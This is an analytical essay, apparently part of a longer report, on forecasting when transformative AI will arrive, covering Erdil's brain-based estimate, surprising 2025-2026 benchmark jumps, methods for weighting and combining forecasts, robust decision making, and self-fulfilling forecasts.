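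The human brain shows that certain resources are enough for human intelligence. By Erdil's estimates, it performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ operations of "training" in the billion seconds before age 30. It learns from one lifetime of experience. Its learning algorithm fits in less than 100 megabytes, because the genome is no larger, and evolution found that algorithm with less than 10⁴⁵ operations. By 2025, developers could match the brain's computation and, for most tasks, its data, and lacked only the algorithm.

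To estimate when they might find it, Erdil spreads probability evenly over powers of ten of computation, from the total developers had already used (between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations) up to 10⁴⁵. If that total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

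Davidson's forecasts showed how much such a result depends on spreading probability over powers of ten instead of years. Steinhardt would also give the brain much less weight, since humans are a class with only one member. Erdil's reasoning is more persuasive about the order in which AI will master tasks. It implied that AI would master scientific reasoning sooner than movement and perception, because evolution gave people no very efficient algorithms for science. AI's recent results in mathematics favor this view over that of an influential 2023 study, which treated a need for scientific skills as protection from automation by language models.

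Skeptics object that "AI is different" is an old argument with a poor record. People who use it can reject any set of past cases, because superintelligence belongs to none of them, and they can dismiss any obstacle by supposing enough intelligence to get around it. No observation could then count against the claim. Even with full records, economists still disagree about how much the internet added to output, so the effects of a machine that doesn't exist should be harder to predict.

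This is a serious problem for claims that nobody can check for decades. But the opposite assumption, that future AI will be like present AI with better scores, has also failed before. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers had spelled out as procedures, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Economists then described AI as a cheap source of predictions, shortly before it began to write essays and code. A claim that AI is different is more credible if it is specific about the difference and has consequences we can observe within a few years. Erdil's claim met both conditions. In March 2025 there was no good test of AI on remote work, but Erdil wrote that current systems would do very badly on one. Erdil added that a straight line through their scores might put success decades or centuries away, but expected that forecast to be wrong.

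### The results of 2025 and 2026

Seven months later, Mazeika and colleagues introduced such a test, the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. A straight line to that score from zero at ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have reached 3.4% by November 2026 and taken more than another century to reach 100%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Erdil's prediction was right, though he gave no score or date that would have allowed a more exact grade.

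All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the jump. If a typical project had ten parts and every part had to be good, the success rate per part would have risen from 69% to 92%. Failures per part would still have fallen by almost three-quarters in 13 months. A forecaster who had tracked parts instead of projects would have had some warning.

Results on the cyber tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) changed even more abruptly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which took five months to design, build and secure. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into that network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

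AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer," Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Britain's AI minister said that nobody had expected a solution until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). These expectations are weak as forecasts because they were reported only after the result and without probabilities. By the minister's account, the error could be as small as a month.

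The test also had no human defenders and no safeguards on the models, so it doesn't measure the risk to a well-guarded company. The outcome was still new to the testers, because both models carried out original security research. AISI had not planted a route into the network, so the models had to find their own.

Pretraining loss had a longer history, but its trend still changed sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to data on OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. A fall of that size means that the model gives the right word about 12% more probability on average. Standard scaling laws would have suggested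 a slowdown.

Raschka said in 2025 that pretraining was not reaching a plateau. This predicted 2026 well, but it was doubtful as a description of OpenAI at the time, because its models' loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although the test set was small and OpenAI had changed how its models split text into tokens.

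If the break is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If that is right, the average since late 2022, about 0.047 a year, is a better guide to future progress than the recent rate, which would give more than three times as much progress in 2027. The same 13 models fit both accounts, so which one forecasters choose depends on what they believe caused the break.

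Other trends held, including the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its highest score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, so someone who extended that trend early on would have been close to right for most of two years. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, which was above the trend. It beat the previous record by five points, a gain that would take about four months at the usual rate.

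A forecaster who extended the slope from before September 2024 would have done much worse, predicting a gain of 14 points in two years instead of 28, because the index then began rising about twice as fast. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), adds that the steady line for the whole industry hid differences between companies. OpenAI's models caused the break in 2024, while Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025.

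Erdil's distinction fits most of this evidence. Extrapolation worked on the index, which covers many tasks that AI could already do, and failed on freelance projects and the hardest network, where scores started close to zero. Loss is the exception, because extrapolation failed there despite years of data on an established measure.

### When methods agree

Forecasters often take comfort when several methods give similar answers. Suppose three methods each predict a date, and each has an error made up of two independent parts, one shared by all three and one of its own. If both parts have a standard deviation of three years, a single method is typically off by about 4.2 years. Averaging the three gives

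$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{3^2}{3}} \approx 3.5 \text{ years}$$

If the errors were entirely separate, the average would be off by only 2.4 years. Adding more methods can never reduce the average's error below the three years that the methods share. The shared error also moves every date by the same amount, so comparing the dates cannot reveal it, and all three could match exactly while being six years too late.

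Measures of AI progress have this problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four metrics sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML, fitted a single straight line. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The other three metrics may all have depended on what companies were training their models to do. If so, they are evidence that progress accelerated on that kind of task, but much weaker evidence about work in general.

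Separate causes can produce agreement too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since that month. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster a few months later. Because the companies and measures differ, the results seem to support a common cause, such as AI speeding up research everywhere. But nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting a delayed benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, and gw's explanation for OpenAI is delayed pretraining. If both are right, two one-time gains happened to arrive close together. That coincidence counts against the pair of explanations, but less so in an industry where companies copy one another.

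A shared assumption can also make every forecast too optimistic. AlphaZero learned in a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving brings better data, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this took over two decades because each round had to be safe. Forecasts based on algorithms, computing power or AI's success at games would all have left out that safety limit and so put self-driving cars too early. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive passably in 10 or 20 hours, so the limit may apply only to systems that need far more data than people do. Nobody has tested how much of the delay would remain if AI learned as efficiently as a teenager.

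## Combining the methods and acting on them

Methods can agree and all be wrong if they share an error. When they disagree, anyone acting on them must decide how much to trust each one. For AI that can do all the work of AI researchers, a forecast based on past skills gave a median date of 2050, while a simulation gave February 2027. Averaging them gives about 2038, more than a decade from either forecast.

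### Weighting the forecasts

It is usually better to average the probabilities than the dates. If forecast i gives the probability Pᵢ that the technology arrives by year t, and wᵢ is the chance that its account of the world is the right one, the combined probability is

$$P(t)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(t)$$

This keeps both the early and the late possibility, and it makes the result wider than the separate forecasts. If forecast i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ is the combined mean, the combined variance is

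$$\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2$$

Suppose one forecast has a mean of 2028 and another has a mean of 2040, each with a standard deviation of two years, and they get equal weight. The combined forecast has a mean of 2034 and a variance of 4 + 36 = 40, so its standard deviation is 6.3 years. Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the disagreement between the two forecasts, which neither includes in its own range.

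Results should change the weights, as when November's surprise cut a forecaster's confidence in the AI Futures Model from 80% to at most 44%. Until results arrive, the weights are judgments. A forecaster with only one model can still add a branch in which the model is wrong, as in the formula for flawed safety arguments. The AI Futures forecasters instead adjusted their model's dates by hand, which is quicker, but readers can't tell how much of the adjustment accounts for each possible error.

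Averaging makes sense only for competing accounts that could each be right. A prior that leaves out known evidence does not meet this condition, so the forecaster should update it before giving it any weight.

### A worked example

The six past skills can supply the prior. Counted from 2024, their durations divide the future into seven equally likely intervals. The first lasts three years and is nearly over, which leaves a one in six chance for each of the others. Five of these end in 2034, 2045, 2054, 2062 and 2073, and the last has no end. Spreading the probability evenly within each interval gives a 7% chance by 2030, 18% by 2035 and 33% by 2045.

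Suppose a trend model gives probabilities of 80%, 95% and 98% for the same years. The forecaster assigns a 50% chance to the model being right, 30% to AI research taking as long as the earlier skills did despite its recent speed, and 20% to both accounts being wrong. The forecaster deliberately keeps the probabilities for that last case vague.

| Account | Weight | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
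| Trend model | 50% | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Past skills | 30% | 7% | 18% | 33% |
| Neither | 20% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Combined | | 47% | 61% | 71% |

Forecasters can also use one method to check another. The estimate based on past skills gives odds of about 1 to 13 that AI arrives by 2030, and the trend model gives odds of 4 to 1. A forecaster who moves from the first to the second needs evidence that is about 50 times as likely if AI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't, and should be able to say what that evidence is.

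Different decisions require different probabilities. An emergency plan that costs $10 million and would save $1 billion if the AI arrives by 2030 is worth writing if the chance of that arrival is above 1%. A safety organization would move staff to urgent work if the same chance were above 30%. A slow project that produces results in 2031 is worth three times as much as a quick one, but nothing if the AI arrives first, so it is the better choice only if it has at least a one in three chance of finishing before the AI arrives. Closing university programming courses would be so hard to undo that it requires a 90% chance that the AI arrives by 2035.

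| Decision | Past skills | Combined | Trend model | Weight on the trend model at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the emergency plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Move staff to urgent work | No | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Start the slow project | Yes | Yes | No | 80% |
| Close programming courses | No | No | Yes | 93% |

(The last column keeps the weights of the other two accounts in a ratio of three to two.) Forecasters who give the trend model any weight between 24% and 80% would make the same four choices, so they don't need to agree on the exact weight unless another decision depends on where it falls in that range.

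### Planning with a wide distribution

Some people recommend that everyone adopt a wide distribution by default, an approach called "broad timelines." Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and few of them have good reason to think their judgment is much better than the others'. Even forecasters known for predicting early dates give wide ranges. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but its 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. The probability was 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

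Slow projects also look better under a wide distribution than talk of early dates suggests. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If transformative AI arrives late, the world would be different by then, perhaps with other leading companies and a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs imports, so plans that depend on today's politics may not work.

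One objection is that the division of work should also depend on how much good the work would do in each case. If early arrival has a 25% chance but each hour of preparation would do four times as much good in that case, early arrival deserves more of the work than its probability suggests. Supporters of this view add that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

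More seriously, people can use a wide distribution as an excuse not to update. Take Kokotajlo's four probabilities and METR's estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by late 2026. Suppose a finding like that had a 50% chance if AI arrives in the current term, 20% if it arrives in the next, 10% in the one after and 5% if it comes later still. The probability of arrival in the current term then rises from 28% to 60%, and the probability of the latest period falls from 24% to 5%. A forecaster could justify keeping the old numbers by arguing that METR's estimate is unreliable, or that such a finding would also be likely if AI arrives late. Repeating that the future is uncertain isn't enough, because the old distribution already included that uncertainty.

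### Policies that survive many futures

Sometimes the people making a decision can't agree on any distribution. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this deep uncertainty, which exists when analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. They propose handling it with robust decision making, a method developed at RAND.

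The method grew out of an argument about combat simulations. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, skeptics at RAND challenged the modelers to predict the war. The modelers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight and not predictions. The skeptics wondered what insight was worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust. Robust decision making gives such models a different job, which is to find out how a plan could fail:

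1. List the policies under consideration.
2. Run each one through hundreds to millions of simulated futures.
3. Measure its regret in each future, meaning how far it falls short of the best available policy there.
4. Search for the conditions that separate the futures where it does tolerably from those where it fails.
5. Revise the policy, often by adding a rule for changing course, and test it again.

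Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. Every fixed policy, from continuing as before to a crash effort, did badly in some plausible futures. A flexible policy did better. It set environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusted efforts annually, easing off if costs rose too high. They then looked for the futures in which this policy did worst and worked out what bet a government would be making if it ignored those futures. They also asked colleagues to invent surprises, added these to the model and tested the policy again.

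An earlier RAND study, for example, compared carbon taxes alone with taxes plus subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 simulated futures, all consistent with economic history from 1950 to 2000. The combination did best except where new technology spread easily and climate damage was low, and there it did only slightly worse than taxes alone. People who disagreed about the climate could therefore see which beliefs would justify leaving out the subsidies.

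For AI, Sarma and colleagues separate policies that help on any timeline from those that depend on one. Building technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems helps on any timeline, while the case for strict near-term safety rules depends on transformative AI arriving early. They suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automates over half of AI research. But they advise against responses that start automatically, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much.

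### Three ways to choose

A small example shows how this approach differs from maximizing expected value. A funder can pay for only urgent work, only slow work, or a mixture. The table gives the value of each option, in arbitrary points, if AI arrives by 2030 and if it does not.

| Option | Early arrival | Late arrival | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Slow work | 10 | 100 | 90 |
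| Mixture | 70 | 80 | 30 |

With the combined forecast of 47%, the expected values are 63, 58 and 75, so the mixture has the highest. The same is true at any probability between 25% and 62.5%. The mixture is also the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is one of several rules for robustness and doesn't use a probability.

A third approach uses imprecise probabilities, a set of distributions instead of one. Suppose the funder will say only that the chance of early arrival is between 7% and 80%. Each option is best for some probability in that range, so the range alone doesn't determine a choice. If the funder compares the options by their lowest expected values, which are 35, 28 and 72, the mixture is again the best.

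Maximizing expected value needs a distribution that people accept. Kunreuther, Heal and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Management and Climate Change*, argue that climate research rarely produces one, so the standard methods can't evaluate policies effectively. The usual defense of maximizing expected value is that every choice implies a probability anyway. A funder who picks the mixture because of its expected value is acting as if the chance were between 25% and 62.5%, and it may be better to discuss that assumption openly. Small errors near those limits do little harm, since two options are worth about the same there, but large errors can be disastrous.

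*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision making as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions. But the results still depend on someone's judgment about which futures and options to include. Suppose the funder adds an emergency option worth 180 points if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late. The largest regrets become 80 for urgent work, 170 for slow work, 110 for the mixture and 100 for the new option. The rule now selects urgent work, although the original numbers haven't changed and the new option isn't the one selected. Counting the share of simulated futures in which a policy succeeds also depends on which futures are included, because it treats every run as equally likely.

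Imprecise probabilities represent ignorance more accurately, but when the range is wide, several options often remain reasonable. To narrow the range, the funder has to make the same judgment they were trying to avoid.

The approaches may differ less in practice than their supporters suggest. In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) compared several of them using a model of a lake that too much pollution could permanently ruin. Three definitions of robustness led to similar policies. They concluded that robust policies may be preferable when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options. With only two options and a decent forecast, maximizing expected value is simpler and probably just as good.

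### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* named the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that a situation will turn out fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction from AI was one distant possibility among many, and that society should "take the plunge." Cowen also made a better point, that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything holds together, so people who argue about AI for long enough will tend to become pessimistic. That is a reason to discount some vivid arguments, but not to assume the danger is small.

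Alexander's counterexample is an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Someone could list 99 harmless explanations and one deadly one, and put the danger at 1%. But the figure depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. Listing 99 ways for the aliens to kill everyone, instead of one, would raise it to 50%. Alexander's own rule of giving 50% to any statement one knows nothing about has a similar defect. "They are invaders," "they are traders" and "they are scientists" would each get 50%, for a total of 150%, though at most one can be the whole truth.

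The fallacy also appeared in reactions to Cotra's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, many critics noticed that the model could be wrong and concluded that they could keep expecting nothing unusual. The model was wrong in the other direction, because AI progressed faster than it assumed. Alexander would treat such forecasts as small updates that reduce near-total uncertainty to partial uncertainty.

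Past false alarms can mislead people in the same way. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a hypothetical doctor who warns a patient against each dose of an untested drug and keeps being wrong. Suppose the drug has a 50% chance of being harmless, and if it is harmful, the dangerous dose is equally likely to be any of ten increasing doses. After nine safe doses, the chance that the drug is harmless has risen to 91%. Yet the risk from the next dose has also risen, from 5% to 9%, because if the drug is harmful, the tenth dose must be the dangerous one.

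The opposite mistake is to treat a possibility that nobody can rule out as a forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe how people can be led to this mistake by the argument that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. The argument has some merit, because a government that builds testing laboratories 20 years early still has useful laboratories. But early regulation can protect large companies from small ones and discourage research, and nobody will ever be able to measure how much research was lost. Taken to extremes, the argument could also justify almost any precaution.

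Comparing the estimated probability with a threshold for each action guards against both mistakes. In the worked example, a 1% chance is enough to justify the emergency plan but far too low to justify ending programming courses.

### Acting on a flawed model

After finding the errors in the model behind *AI 2027*, titotal argued that people should not base major life decisions on it, and should prefer plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and avoid those that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong. Defenders of acting on the forecast reply that people who ignore it still rely on a model, usually an unstated one in which the coming decades resemble the last few. They also say that decisions such as saving less, having children later or leaving university to work on AI safety do limited damage if AI arrives later than forecast. That is fair for a student who can return to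 university, but less so for someone who postpones having children until they no longer can.

Doing nothing isn't automatically safer for the funder. If the true chance of early arrival is 7%, a funder who trusts a model's estimate of 80% will fund urgent work and lose 59 points compared with the best choice. If the true chance is 80%, a funder who assumes 7% will fund slow work and lose 58 points.

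Sometimes a mixture of urgent and slow work is not a good compromise. In AI policy, for example, what is possible within five years may have little in common with what is possible over thirty. Suppose the mixture were worth only 40 points whether the technology arrived early or late. The funder should then choose urgent work if the chance of early arrival is above 44% and slow work if it is below. Even a rough forecast would be valuable if it showed whether that chance was probably above or below 44%. A bad model is most dangerous when it is precise enough to settle such a choice and nobody outside the team has checked it.

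Sarma and colleagues therefore want influential forecasting models to face the kind of adversarial review that climate and economic models get. Outsiders would rebuild the models and test their inputs, and other teams would develop rivals with different structures. Review teams would look for scenarios in which the forecasts break down, and a public record would list what each model assumes. The reviewers would be independent of the AI companies. (Language models from three of those companies did most of the drafting of this recommendation, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.)

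So far, much of this work has depended on volunteers such as titotal. It also has to be done quickly. The AI Futures Project published four sets of forecasts in the 12 months to November 2026, so a review that took a year would examine a version nobody still used. Sarma and colleagues concede that most of their research program won't matter if AGI arrives very soon. Reviewers could start with the assumptions that stay the same between versions, such as how much more progress comes from faster research.

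### Forecasts that help to make the future

The discussion so far has treated the future as independent of the forecast, but published forecasts can change what people do. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, began as an observation. The semiconductor industry then planned around it, and companies expected to fall behind if they didn't keep up. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." A forecast can also be self-defeating, for example if a warning leads people to prevent the disaster it predicts.

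Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, applied this objection to *AI 2027* in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica of *Reboot* magazine. Huang thinks that trying to predict AI's effects accurately is counterproductive, because a polished forecast by people with strong track records makes the outcome seem inevitable. The scenario does little to show readers where they could change events. Huang would prefer forecasts of narrow, well-defined outcomes, with causal explanations that show people where to intervene.

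By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that it had that much influence. He thought policy recommendations would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default, and he preferred a broad public debate to lobbying a few powerful people. Huang suspected that he underrated his influence and asked why the team hadn't waited and published both together. (The AI Futures Project later published a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*.)

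When a forecast affects the outcome, accuracy alone can't determine which forecast to publish. Suppose investors fund a technology only if a respected forecaster gives it more than a 50% chance of success, and it has an 80% chance with their money and a 20% chance without it. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would both be accurate, because the first would lead investors to fund the technology and the second would not. A perfect calibration record therefore wouldn't show that the forecaster had chosen well between them.

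Few forecasters have that much power. Moore's law shaped the chip industry because companies adopted it as a plan, and there is no comparable evidence that *AI 2027* changed the pace of AI. But the problem grows as governments and investors pay more attention to forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies or levels of investment. In the example, the forecaster would publish both probabilities, 80% with the money and 20% without it, and let the investors decide.
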